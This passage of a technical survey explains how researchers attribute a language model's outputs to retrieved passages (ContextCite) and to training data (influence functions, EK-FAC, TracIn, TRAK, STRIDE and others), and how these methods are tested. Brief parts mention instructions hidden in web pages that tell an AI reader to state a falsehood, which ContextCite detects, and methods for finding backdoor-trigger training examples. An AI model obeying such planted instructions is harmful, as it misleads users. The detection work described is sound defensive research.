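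Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had built from the same Qwen model by rewarding it for correct final answers. The agents' citations were no more faithful than the original model's, though the experiment could have missed an improvement smaller than about seven percentage points. This makes sense because a correct answer earned the same reward whichever passage the agent cited.

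### Removing parts of the input

The deletion test from the first section is a more direct way to find out which passages an answer depended on. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues at MIT developed a systematic version of it, which they describe in *ContextCite* (2024). Their method works on any part of an answer and usually treats each sentence in the retrieved documents as a separate source. It has four steps:

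1. A program removes a random selection of sentences from the model's input. Each sentence has a 50 per cent chance of staying.
2. It runs the model on what is left and records the probability p of the original statement. The model doesn't write a new answer.
3. It repeats this with other random selections, for example 32 times.
4. It fits a formula that predicts the probability from the sentences that were present.

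The formula is

ln(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

where d is the number of sentences, and v₁ is 1 if the first sentence was present and 0 if it wasn't. The weight w₁ is that sentence's score. The left side is the logit of p. A probability has to lie between 0 and 1, but its logit can be any number, so a sum of weights can predict it more easily.

With 98 sentences and only 32 runs, many different sets of weights would fit the data perfectly. The method therefore uses LASSO, which penalizes the total size of the weights and so sets most of them to zero. This is reasonable because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, a question about the weather in Antarctica, two of the 98 sentences explained nearly all of the variation, and 32 runs were enough to find them.

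#### Two articles with the same fact

Random removal also helps when two articles contain the same fact. Suppose the newspaper and the agency each have one sentence saying the bridge closed on Tuesday. The model gives "Tuesday" a probability of 95 per cent (a logit of about 3) if at least one sentence is there, and 27 per cent (a logit of about −1) if both are missing. Deleting one sentence at a time would give both a score of zero.

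With random removal, both sentences are missing in about a quarter of the runs. If we ignore the LASSO penalty, the best fit gives each sentence a weight of 2, half the difference between 3 and −1. The weights credit the right sentences, but the formula is not exact, because a sum of separate weights can't represent the fact that either sentence would have been enough. It predicts a logit of 4 with both sentences, 2 with one and 0 with neither, where the true values are 3, 3 and −1.

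The model's parameters can act like another copy of the fact, one that nobody can remove. If the model gives "1962" a probability of 95 per cent with or without the newspaper article, the article scores close to zero. This shows that the model didn't need the article for the date, but the article may still have contributed to the answer when it was there.

#### What the scores add to a link

A link shows a reader where to look for confirmation. A ContextCite score estimates how much a passage changed the probability of the model's words, even when the passage contradicts them. If the newspaper mentions three cracked supports and the model wrote "two", a search for supporting text finds nothing, but ContextCite can identify the sentence that the model reproduced incorrectly. Worledge and colleagues would call this a contributive attribution, though to a document in the input rather than to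 training data.

The scores can also expose text that influenced an answer but should not have, such as an instruction hidden in a web page that tells any AI reading it to say the bridge is open. Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted instructions of this kind in documents, and their method ranked the planted text as the most influential source in more than 95 per cent of cases. They also found that a model judged the correctness of its own answers better when given only the highest-scoring sentences instead of the whole input.

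ContextCite tested its scores by removing the highest-ranked sentences and measuring how far the probability of the statement fell. The tests used two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. Even with only 32 runs, the method did as well as or better than the alternatives tested, including similarity of meaning and the model's attention weights, which govern how much each token draws on the others. Attention came close for Llama but did badly for Phi.

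The scores can understate a source's contribution when an answer repeats itself, because the program keeps the earlier part of the answer in place when it measures a later statement. If the chatbot mentions the cracks in its first sentence and again in its last, it can copy the second mention from the first, so the newspaper may get a low score for the second mention.

#### What it costs, and who can run it

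ContextCite needs 32 extra runs of the model for an input of 98 sentences, whereas deleting one sentence at a time would take 98. Each run takes less computation than writing an answer, because the model only has to score existing words, and on average half of the retrieved text is missing. Each run also gives probabilities for every sentence of the answer, so the 32 runs don't have to be repeated for each one. Still, the computation would add up for a search engine with millions of users, and for a research agent that reads dozens of long pages.

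The method requires the exact passages the model received and the probabilities it assigned to its own words. The company that operates a chatbot has both, but a reader sees only the answer and its links. Oumi couldn't be sure which text Google had given to Gemini. In practice, outsiders can check whether a cited source supports an answer, but they depend on the company to find out whether the model used it.

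Later research examines the model's internals and its training. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) starts from Wallat and colleagues' definition and studies how a model produces citations internally, which could eventually make repeated runs less necessary. Khan and Bhuyan propose including attribution in the reward used to train search agents. Removal tests could supply such a reward, since a model would receive it only for citing passages that its answer needed.

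## Estimating which training examples shaped an output

The deletion test takes seconds for a retrieved article but requires a new training run for a training text. To find out whether an old report about another bridge led the chatbot to write "two" cracked supports, the developer would have to retrain the model without that report, leave everything else unchanged, and compare the probability of the sentence under the two models.

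Nobody can afford to retrain a model without each text in turn. If a training run costs $1 million, testing 10 million texts this way would cost $10 trillion. Comparing one run that includes a text with one that omits it might not reveal the text's effect anyway. Training usually starts from random numbers and goes through the data in random order, so two runs on identical data can produce slightly different models, and one text among millions may matter less than that difference. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) adds that deleting one of several near-identical texts will probably change nothing, even if the copies together had a large effect.

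### The influence function

A technique from statistics gives an estimate without retraining. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied it to modern machine learning. Instead of removing a training example *z*, we imagine giving it slightly more weight. Let L(θ) be the average loss over all n training examples and ℓ(z, θ) the loss on *z*. We then look for the parameters θ(ε) that minimise

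L(θ) + ε ℓ(z, θ)

If ε is zero, these are the parameters of the existing model. If ε is −1/n, the extra term cancels the share of *z* in the average, which amounts to removing it. The derivation has four steps, in which ∇ stands for the gradient:

1. At a minimum the slope is zero in every direction, so ∇L(θ(ε)) + ε∇ℓ(z, θ(ε)) = 0.
2. This has to stay true as ε changes. Differentiating at ε = 0 gives H · dθ/dε + ∇ℓ(z, θ) = 0, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L.
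3. Solving for the change in the parameters gives dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇ℓ(z, θ).
4. The chain rule turns this into the change in f, the loss on the test sentence: df/dε = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ).

The last line is the influence function. The effect of giving *z* more weight is minus the test gradient, times the inverse Hessian, times the gradient at *z*. To estimate the effect of removing *z*, we multiply by −1/n:

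f(θ₋z) − f(θ) ≈ (1/n) ∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ)

The gradient at *z*, the old bridge report, shows how training on the report pushes the model's parameters. The test gradient shows which parameter changes would make the sentence about the cracks more likely. If the two point in broadly similar directions, removing the report from the training data should make the sentence less likely.

The Hessian determines how far a push moves the parameters. It records how the slope of the loss for each parameter changes when any parameter changes, so it has one row and one column per parameter. In some directions the training loss curves upwards steeply because moving the parameters that way would make the other examples fit much worse. Extra weight on *z* hardly moves the parameters in those directions, but the same push moves them a long way in a flat direction. Koh and Liang call this curvature the "resistance"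 of the other training points, and multiplying by the inverse Hessian amounts to dividing the push by it.

### An example with three points

A one-parameter model shows what the formula gets right and wrong. We fit the line y = kx to the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 6) by least squares, choosing the k with the smallest total squared error. That k is the sum of the products xy divided by the sum of the squares x², or 23/14, about 1.64. Without the third point, the line y = x fits perfectly, so k is 1.

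Now we use the influence function to predict this change. At k = 23/14, the line misses the third point by 15/14, and the gradient of the squared error there is −2 × 3 × 15/14, about −6.43. The Hessian is a single number, because there is only one parameter. It is the second derivative of the average loss, 2 × 14/3, or about 9.33. Removing the point should therefore change k by a third of −6.43/9.33, about −0.23, which gives 1.41. The direction is right, but the predicted drop is only about a third of the true one. For the other two points the formula does better:

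| Point removed | Share of the curvature | k after refitting | k predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1/14 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| (2, 2) | 4/14 | 1.90 | 1.83 |
| (3, 6) | 9/14 | 1.00 | 1.41 |

The third point strongly affects the fit. Each point adds x² to the curvature, so the third supplies 9 of the 14 units. The formula uses the full curvature of 14, but removing the point leaves only 5, so k moves 14/5 times as far as predicted. Multiplying the predicted drop of 0.23 by 14/5 gives the true drop of 0.64.

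A single text among millions usually contributes a tiny share of the curvature of the training loss, which makes the influence-function estimate of the effect of removing it more accurate. Removing everything from one large publisher could take away a much larger share. Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, warn that the estimate can be inaccurate when removing a group changes the parameters a lot, and they add a second-order term to correct it.

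The third point harms the prediction at the test point (4, 4). The fitted line gives 6.57 there, a squared error of 6.61. The influence function predicts that removing the third point would reduce this error by about 4.7, but refitting without it reduces the error to zero.

### What goes wrong in a language model

The Hessian of a model with one billion parameters has a billion billion entries, which would take up four million terabytes at four bytes each. Koh and Liang avoid storing the matrix. A program can multiply the Hessian by a list of numbers about as quickly as it computes a gradient, and by repeating this it can approximate the inverse Hessian times the test gradient. It can then reuse that result for every training example, combining it with the example's gradient. But the approximation often takes thousands of rounds and must be redone for each new test sentence.

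The derivation also assumes that training reached a minimum of the loss and that there is only one. Developers stop training a language model before it reaches a minimum, and many settings of the parameters can fit the data about equally well. The Hessian may then have no inverse, or the loss may curve downwards in some directions. Researchers usually replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, a related matrix that never has negative curvature, and add a small constant, called damping, to the curvature in every direction. Deng and colleagues caution that the constant is hard to choose without knowing the right answer, and that too small a value can make the estimates much worse.

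Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) explain in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* that the repaired formula no longer approximates retraining from scratch. It approximates what would happen if someone took the finished model, gave *z* more weight, and adjusted the parameters while penalising large changes to them or to the model's other outputs. This calculation would probably miss the influence of an early text that led the model to organise its knowledge differently.

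In *Enhancing Training Data Attribution for Large Language Models with Fitting Error Consideration*, Wu, Pang and colleagues (2024) try to correct for incomplete training instead. They leave out the Hessian, average the scores over several versions of the model saved during fine-tuning, and subtract the base model's score.

### Approximating the curvature with EK-FAC

Anthropic says that before 2023, researchers had used influence functions only on models with at most hundreds of millions of parameters. Grosse and colleagues, whose paper is the source of Anthropic's shutdown example, applied them to models with up to 52 billion parameters by using an approximation called Eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature (EK-FAC).

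EK-FAC first treats the layers as independent, which splits the huge curvature matrix into one block per layer. It then builds each block from two small matrices, one recording which of the layer's inputs tend to be active together and the other recording how the gradients at its outputs vary together. Multiplying each entry of one by each entry of the other gives the whole block. This would be exact only if the inputs were statistically independent of the output gradients. To reduce the error, EK-FAC measures the curvature again along each direction that the two small matrices define.

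A layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million weights, and its exact block would contain 16 trillion numbers. The two small matrices contain only 17 million numbers, and the corrections add another 4 million. This total is still 5.25 times the number of weights, so Grosse and colleagues simplified the matrices further for their largest models.

The developer has to fit EK-FAC only once per model. Afterwards, the expensive part is computing a gradient for every training text, which for the whole training set would cost as much as the original training. Grosse and colleagues tried two ways around this:

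- **Filtering.** A keyword search picks the 10,000 training texts that share the most distinctive words with the output. This is cheap, but it hides texts with a similar theme and different wording. For the sentence about the bridge, it would find other reports of cracked supports and might miss a relevant passage about a dam.
- **Batching.** The program computes each training gradient once and compares it with many outputs at the same time. To fit hundreds of test gradients into memory, it stores them in compressed form.

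With batching, the search covered at least 10 million passages of 512 tokens each, or about 5 billion tokens. This was only a fraction of the training data, so the search probably missed more influential passages. The analysis also covered only the layers that process each token separately, and left out the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens.

Because EK-FAC treats layers separately, a passage's score is a sum over layers, and the program can divide it further among the passage's tokens. The token scores can be misleading, because a full stop may receive a high score if the network represents the meaning of the whole sentence there.

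The time EK-FAC saves depends on the number of outputs to explain. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models*, timed several methods on a tiny model with about 1.6 million parameters. EK-FAC took 1.2 hours to prepare and then 3.6 seconds to score 500 training texts for one output. An iterative method like the one Koh and Liang used needed no preparation but took 15 minutes per output. At those speeds, EK-FAC is faster overall from the fifth output on.

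### Following the training run with TracIn

TracIn, the method of Garima and colleagues, needs no Hessian. It goes back over the training run and adds up how much the test loss fell each time the program trained on *z*. For a small step, this fall is roughly the learning rate, η, times the product of the two gradients at that moment. (The learning rate sets the size of the steps.) Replaying every step would be impractical, so the usual version relies on checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training:

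score = Σ ηᵢ ∇ℓ(z, θᵢ) · ∇f(θᵢ)

Here θᵢ stands for the parameters at checkpoint i. The developer has to keep these checkpoints and compute gradients for each candidate text at each one. The formula assumes that training visits each example once between checkpoints and that the learning rate stays constant during that time. Garima and colleagues derive it for plain gradient descent. The derivation needs changes for optimisers such as Adam, but they expect the checkpoint formula to stay the same.

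TracIn divides the improvement during training among the examples, rather than estimating what would happen without *z*. Two identical reports therefore both get credit, even though deleting either one would have changed nothing. According to *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), the step-by-step version almost certainly gives identical examples different scores, because training uses them at different moments. The checkpoint version gives them the same score.

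The choice of checkpoints can even reverse the sign of a score, and both signs can be correct for their stage of training. Suppose we train the line y = kx by gradient descent, starting at k = 0. There, both the third point and the test point (4, 4) push k up, so the product of their gradients is positive and the third point helps. At the end of training, k is 1.64. The third point still pushes k up but the test point now pushes it down, so the product is negative.

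Checkpoints take up a lot of space, and each one adds another round of gradients to compute. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) notes that researchers often use only the last one, which reduces TracIn to a simple product of two gradients and can make unusual examples with large gradients look more influential than they are. On a small image model, Garima and colleagues found that one checkpoint from the middle of training came closer to the step-by-step scores than the last one did, because late gradients are small. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also warns that relying on selected checkpoints can reduce accuracy.

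### Shrinking the gradients with TRAK and LoGra

A gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters. For a model with one billion parameters, that is 4 gigabytes per training text, or 40 million gigabytes for 10 million texts. Random projection makes storage possible by multiplying each gradient by a fixed random matrix, which shortens it to, say, 4,096 numbers. The shortened gradients for all 10 million texts take up about 160 gigabytes, and their dot products stay close to those of the original gradients on average.

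TRAK, which Sung Min Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines such projections with a simplified influence function. It replaces the Hessian with a small matrix computed from the shortened gradients, and usually averages the results over several models trained on random parts of the data. It assumes that the output changes roughly in proportion to small changes in the parameters. In the test by Bao and colleagues, TRAK took 18.6 hours to prepare, mostly because of the extra models, but only 0.05 seconds per output. Its total time would drop below EK-FAC's after about 18,000 outputs.

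LoGra, from Sang Keun Choe and colleagues (2024), avoids computing the full gradient. The gradient of a layer's weights is the product of the layer's inputs and the gradients at its outputs. LoGra shortens both before multiplying them, and stores the result for later queries. It still needs an approximation of the curvature, though a much smaller one. Its main assumption is that the directions it discards don't matter much for the comparison.

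### Learning from many retrainings with datamodels

Datamodels, which Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2022, return to actual retraining but leave out many examples at once. The researcher trains many models on random subsets of the data, records the output of interest from each, and fits a formula that predicts this output from the examples in the subset. The formula is a sum with one weight per example, as in ContextCite, which removes sentences from the input rather than training examples.

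This is the most direct of the practical methods because its weights come from real training runs and require no assumption about curvature. But like ContextCite, it assumes that separate effects add up. It also requires a great many training runs, and even a few hundred are infeasible for a large language model. Once the models are trained, the researcher can reuse them by running each one on a new sentence and fitting new weights.

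### Shaking the model instead of inverting the Hessian

The newer methods mostly aim to lower the cost. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, replace the inverse Hessian with a statistical experiment. A program moves the parameters around in small, partly random steps that stay close to the finished model. After each step, it records the loss on every training text and on the output. If the loss on the old bridge report and the loss on the sentence about the cracks tend to rise and fall together, the report supports the sentence. The Bayesian influence is minus the covariance of the two losses:

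influence = −Cov(ℓ(z, θ), f(θ))

In simple models with a proper minimum, this method agrees with the ordinary influence function to a first approximation. It also works for any kind of layer and can compare every token of a training text with every token of the output at once. It assumes that the random steps explore the model's surroundings well, which is hard to guarantee. The researcher also has to decide how far the steps may go, and this choice partly defines what the method measures.

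Kreer and colleagues found that their Bayesian method was about a hundred times as fast as EK-FAC for the largest models they timed, but they compared the two on only 400 training passages and 18 outputs. With 2,000 random draws, the Bayesian method required about 836,000 runs of the model, each on a single text. Searching 10 million passages the same way would take 20 billion runs, whereas EK-FAC needs one gradient per passage. The Bayesian method is therefore attractive for closely examining a short list of candidate passages, but much less so for finding them. In conference slides with the same title, Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026) put its current limits at about 3 billion parameters and 50 million tokens, which is about 1 per cent of the text that Grosse and colleagues searched.

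### Reaching back past fine-tuning

Developers first train a chatbot's model on a large collection of text and then fine-tune it on a smaller set, for example to follow instructions. The ordinary influence function covers only one stage of training, but Bao and colleagues extend it to two. Their formula takes the gradient of a pretraining text in the pretrained model, applies the inverse curvature of pretraining and then that of fine-tuning, and compares the result with the gradient of the output in the fine-tuned model.

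The method assumes that fine-tuning changed the parameters only a little. In the two pairs of models tested, the change was at most 8 per cent of the size of the original weights. The method needs both versions of the model and a set of EK-FAC matrices for each. Each set takes 3 to 5.25 times as much space as the model's weights, so two sets take 6 to 10.5 times as much. To avoid computing gradients for the whole pretraining set, the program first searches for texts with a similar meaning. This search depends less on exact words than a keyword search does, but it can still miss texts that are only distantly related.

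Bao and colleagues tried it on a model with 3 billion parameters. When the model answered that fortune cookies originated in China, the top-scoring encyclopedia article said they are not a tradition there and described a very similar cookie from nineteenth-century Japan. As with ContextCite, a text can score high without supporting the answer.

### Training on the output and looking back

We can also estimate influence in reverse, by training the model on the output and measuring how its loss on the training texts changes. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) make two copies of the model. They train one for ten steps to make the output more likely and the other for ten steps to make it less likely, while limiting changes to parameters that matter for the rest of the training data. They then compute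 the loss of every training text under both copies and treat the texts with the largest difference as the most influential.

The method assumes that influence works roughly the same in both directions. If training the model on the sentence about the cracks changes how well it predicts the old report, then training on the report should have shaped the sentence. The method needs only two ordinary runs of the model for each training text, rather than a gradient. But each new output requires two new copies of the model and another pass over all the data, so the computation can't be shared across outputs as it can with EK-FAC. The score also ignores the sign of the difference, so it doesn't show whether a text made the output more or less likely.

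Berdoz and colleagues tested the method on small GPT-2-style models, one trained on 230 million tokens from Wikipedia and one on 2 million tokens of literature. At that size, a pass over the data takes little compute. For a commercial model trained on trillions of tokens, two passes for every question would be far too slow without a filter.

### Simulating the retrainings with STRIDE

Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, combine the idea behind datamodels with a cheap substitute for retraining. The method has three steps:

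1. It assigns each training example to several of, say, 1,000 overlapping subsets.
2. For each subset, it trains a small add-on that shifts the predictions of the unchanged model, so that they improve on that subset and stay about the same elsewhere.
3. For a new output, it switches on each add-on in turn, measures the change in loss, and works out which few examples would best explain all the changes.

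Laboratories do something similar when they pool blood samples and work out from the pooled results who is infected. This works if few people are infected. In the largest case that Dagli and colleagues describe, with 11.4 million training examples, about 617 subsets would in theory be enough to identify the examples that mattered if there were only 50 of them.

That assumption is questionable. Grosse and colleagues found that in a model with 22 billion parameters, the top 1 per cent of the passages they searched accounted for only 12 to 52 per cent of the positive influence, though they call this a crude measure that may understate the concentration. If influence is spread that widely, STRIDE can still find strong contributors, but a short list of them would leave out much of the total influence.

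It is also unclear how closely the add-ons follow real retraining. Dagli and colleagues say in their introduction that the add-ons are fitted to actual retraining, but the procedure they describe uses no retrained models. An add-on that improves predictions on a subset imitates extra training on that subset, and the result may differ from what retraining the model without the subset would show.

For a model with 1.38 billion parameters, STRIDE took 9.9 hours and 8.4 gigabytes of memory on a single graphics processor. Dagli and colleagues estimate that LoGra would take 52 hours and that AirRep, which learns to score texts by comparing their representations in a model, would take 116 hours. They extrapolated both figures because neither method could finish at that size. A plain comparison of text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, took only 3 hours, but it measures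 similarity, not influence. The researchers also applied STRIDE to a model with 32 billion parameters, but only to look at individual examples.

All the methods need the model's parameters or the ability to train it, and all need training texts to search:

| Method | Question answered | Main cost | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the example | What would the output be if the example had never been there? | A training run per example | All training data and the training software |
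| Influence function with EK-FAC | How would the finished model shift if the example had slightly more weight? | One fit per model, then a gradient per candidate text | Parameters and candidate texts |
| TracIn | How much did training on the example improve this output along the way? | A gradient per candidate at every checkpoint | Checkpoints, learning rates and candidate texts |
| TRAK, LoGra | Same as the influence function, using shortened gradients | A pass over the data and storage; for TRAK, usually extra models | Parameters and candidate texts; for TRAK, usually the means to train |
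| Datamodels | How does the output depend on which examples are in the training set? | Hundreds of training runs or more | All training data and the training software |
| Bayesian influence function | Do the losses on the example and the output vary together near the finished model? | Thousands of runs on every candidate | Parameters, training data and candidate texts |
| Multi-stage influence function | Which pretraining texts shaped the output of a fine-tuned model? | Two EK-FAC fits, then a gradient per candidate | Both versions of the model and data from both stages |
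| Bidirectional optimisation | Which training texts change most when the model learns or unlearns the output? | 20 training steps and two passes over the data per output | Parameters and training data |
| STRIDE | Which few examples best explain the simulated effects of many subsets? | Training the add-ons once, then a quick calculation per output | Parameters, internal activations and training data |

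## Testing whether attribution names the right data

Two attribution methods can rank the same training texts quite differently. For the "two" cracked supports, one method might rank an old bridge report first and the other a passage about a dam. Nobody knows the true ranking for a large language model, so researchers test the methods in cases where they can find out, or decide in advance, which data mattered.

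### Removing the top-ranked texts

The most direct test is to retrain the model without the texts that a method ranks highest and measure how much less likely the output becomes. Removing any data changes a model a little, so for comparison the researcher also retrains it without an equal amount of randomly chosen data.

In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) tested attribution on a model with 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on 130 million tokens, mostly from texts related to hazardous knowledge, and ranked the tokens by their influence on a biosecurity test. Retraining without the top 10 per cent raised the model's loss on the test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10 per cent.

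A result like this shows that the ranking picked out influential data. A failed removal test is harder to interpret, because the remaining data may contain the same information. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2-type models on Wikipedia with and without the sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. The reduced version also left out many sentences that mentioned only one half. By their figures, the model trained on the full version knew roughly 660 of the facts tested, and the model trained on the reduced version got only 261 of those wrong. Since removing every obvious source left most of the facts in place, removing the ten top-ranked texts may well change nothing.

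### The linear datamodeling score

A removal test examines only the top of a ranking. The linear datamodeling score, which Park and colleagues introduced in *TRAK* (2023), measures how well a method predicts the effect of many different changes to the training data:

1. The researcher draws random subsets of the training data, often half of it each time.
2. For each subset, the researcher adds up the method's scores for the texts in it. The sum is the prediction.
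3. The researcher trains a model on each subset and records the actual output.
4. The score is the rank correlation between predictions and outputs. It is 1 if both put the subsets in the same order, around 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if the orders are opposite.

Suppose there are only four training texts. For the word "two" in the sentence about the cracks, a method gives the old bridge report a score of 5, the dam passage 3, a ferry timetable 1, and a report about three cracked supports −2. We train on four subsets of two texts each:

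| Training subset | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Probability of "two" | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge report, dam passage | 8 | 1 | 60% | 1 |
| Bridge report, ferry timetable | 6 | 2 | 40% | 3 |
| Dam passage, three-crack report | 1 | 3 | 45% | 2 |
| Ferry timetable, three-crack report | −1 | 4 | 20% | 4 |

The ranks differ by 0, 1, 1 and 0. With m subsets and rank differences d, the correlation is

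1 − 6Σd² / (m(m² − 1)) = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8

A random ordering of four subsets would do at least this well one time in six, so researchers use many more subsets. *LoRIF* (2026) describes a test with 100 subsets and five small GPT-2 models for each, or 500 training runs in total.

The five models per subset are there to average out the randomness of training. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, show how much this randomness matters. If λ is the ratio of training noise to the real differences between subsets, and R is the number of runs per subset, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation shrinks to

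true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

For a small image classifier, they estimate λ at about 3.4, so even a perfect method would score only about 0.48 with one run per subset and 0.77 with five. For GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, where λ is about 0.39, a perfect method would score about 0.85 with one run and 0.96 with five. We therefore can't directly compare scores from papers that used different numbers of runs. Vary and colleagues estimate the noise from as few as two runs per subset and correct for it, so they can reproduce the usual five-run score with two to five times fewer retrainings.

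The score is also limited because it adds up separate effects. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that such sums can discard joint effects. ContextCite had the same problem with the two articles that contained the same fact.

### Planting the answer

Researchers can also plant examples in the training data and see whether a method finds them. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts. In one task, the documents described made-up functions that always return the same value. Because the functions were invented, the model could only have learned about them from the planted documents.

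With one document per function, TRAK ranked the right document first about 90 per cent of the time and EK-FAC 70 per cent. With 50 differently worded documents per function, TRAK recovered less than 10 per cent of them and EK-FAC 45 per cent. TRAK's score fell close to zero when irrelevant documents imitated the wording of the question. BM25, a decades-old keyword search that gives rare words more weight, did well throughout because the function names were distinctive.

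Yu and colleagues traced much of the problem to the loss. Let p be the probability that the model gives to a token in a training document. The gradient of the usual loss at that token is (1 − p) times the gradient of the negative log-odds, −ln(p/(1 − p)). If the model has learned a fact so well that p is 99 per cent at the token that states it, the usual gradient there is only a hundredth of the log-odds gradient, and the gradients from the rest of the document outweigh it. The researchers switched to the log-odds and counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. This raised the share of planted documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points. On a separate benchmark of real facts, the new loss alone improved the results of removal and retraining by a factor of up to 4.9.

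### Poor results on language models

The best-known negative result also comes from planted data. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions perform poorly in most settings. They fine-tuned Llama2-7b and Mistral-7b by training a small add-on to each model, then compared three influence estimates with representation similarity, a simple baseline that compares the model's internal activations for two texts.

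They set three tasks: finding the harmful examples behind a harmful answer, finding examples of the same class as a test question, and finding examples with the same backdoor trigger, a phrase that switches on harmful behaviour. Accuracy is how often the top-ranked example was of the expected kind. The ranges cover both models and, for the influence estimates, all three methods:

| Task | Influence estimates | Representation similarity |
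|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples, half of the data | 83–95% | 98–100% |
| Harmful examples, 8% of the data | 0.1–21% | 96–98% |
| Same emotion | 27–44% | 89–92% |
| Same grammatical task | 14–54% | 100% |
| Same type of arithmetic | 94–99% | 100% |
| Same backdoor trigger, one trigger in use | 72–82% | 100% |
| Same backdoor trigger, five triggers in use | 16–43% | 96–100% |

When 8 per cent of the examples are harmful, a random pick is right 8 per cent of the time. On Llama2, none of the three influence estimates did better than that.

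One possible cause, according to Li and colleagues, is that the damping used to make the Hessian invertible can overwhelm the curvature information, which reduces the formula to a plain product of gradients. This fits their results, in which estimates with and without the Hessian often scored the same. They also suggest that fine-tuning may stop at a point where the gradients are unreliable.

The third cause, which they consider the most fundamental, is that a change in the parameters need not reflect a change in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama2 on harmful examples raised the success rate of harmful prompts from 0.24 per cent to 91 per cent, while harmless examples raised it only to 0.48 per cent. Both moved the parameters by the same distance. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the influence function multiplies the parameter change by the test gradient. It therefore accounts for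 direction, and two moves of equal length can have very different effects on the output.

The tests also favour a baseline that measures similarity, because Li and colleagues assumed that examples of the same kind were the most influential. A harmless example with numbered steps might have helped the model write harmful instructions with numbered steps. As a check, they fine-tuned new models on only the examples that each method selected, and representation similarity again did best on emotions and grammar. This is evidence that representation similarity picks useful training data, but it doesn't establish what the original model would have done without those examples. Li and colleagues also did not test EK-FAC, which did better than most gradient methods in the experiments by Yu and colleagues.

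### How simple baselines compare

*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared attribution methods with simpler tools on three practical tasks. No method was best on all three.

Using attribution to choose pretraining data was hardly worth the extra computation. A 1-billion-parameter model averaged 49.8 per cent on seven tests when the data for the later of its two training stages was chosen at random. Choosing that data with either BM25 or gradient similarity raised the average to 50.3 per cent, but gradient similarity took 11 times as much computation as random selection. The best result, 50.6 per cent, came from a classifier that rates how educational a text is and adds only 7 per cent to the computation.

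Jiao and colleagues tested whether attribution methods could find fewer than 100 unsafe training examples hidden among 10,000 harmless ones, scoring detection on a scale where 1 is perfect. With Llama-3.1-8B, representation similarity scored 0.99 and the best gradient method 0.63. When the researchers added safe refusals of toxic requests, which look much like the unsafe examples, those scores fell to 0.59 and 0.37, while the safety classifier WildGuard fell only from 0.83 to 0.82. A classifier is therefore the better choice for a developer who only wants to remove toxic text. But attribution methods estimate which examples caused a particular answer, which a classifier doesn't do, and retraining without the 30 examples that one gradient method ranked highest made the models safer.

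Attribution did best at tracing facts, in a test where Jiao and colleagues made keyword search harder by replacing names in the supporting documents with related but wrong ones, such as Google for Microsoft. With the same 8-billion-parameter model, gradient similarity found 63 per cent of the relevant documents in its top 50 results, compared with 31 per cent for BM25, a keyword search method. Representation similarity also found 63 per cent, so attribution's advantage over simple methods was mostly over keyword search.

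BM25 did so much better in the experiments with invented functions because the questions and documents there shared unusual names. Yu and colleagues blame such differences in design for the conflicting results of earlier benchmarks. A ranking of methods from one benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how well they would do on another kind of question.

### A different question from retraining

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) argue in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that an influence function can disagree with retraining without being wrong. For several small networks, they deleted training examples one at a time and compared the estimated effects with the real ones. For five image classifiers, the rank correlation with retraining from scratch was between −0.08 and 0.12, which is practically no relation. The correlation with another quantity, the proximal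 Bregman response function, was between 0.52 and 0.99.

To compute this quantity, one starts from the finished parameters θ₀ and looks for the θ that minimises

(1/n) Σ D(yᵢ(θ), yᵢ(θ₀)) − (1/n) ℓ(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖²

Here yᵢ is the model's output on training example i, D measures how far that output has moved, and λ is now the damping constant. The middle term favors parameters that make the model worse at *z*. The other two terms keep its outputs and parameters close to what they were. The influence function therefore estimates a small adjustment to the finished model, not the model the developer would have had without *z*, as Grosse and colleagues also explain.

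A developer looking for mislabelled examples can work with the finished model, and Bae and colleagues show that their quantity is suitable for this. But a publisher who wants to know what the model would be like without its archive needs to know what retraining would produce. The argument made by Bae and colleagues also doesn't account for the results of Li and colleagues, because Li and colleagues looked for planted examples and did not compare the estimates with retraining.

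### Higher scores, mostly on small models

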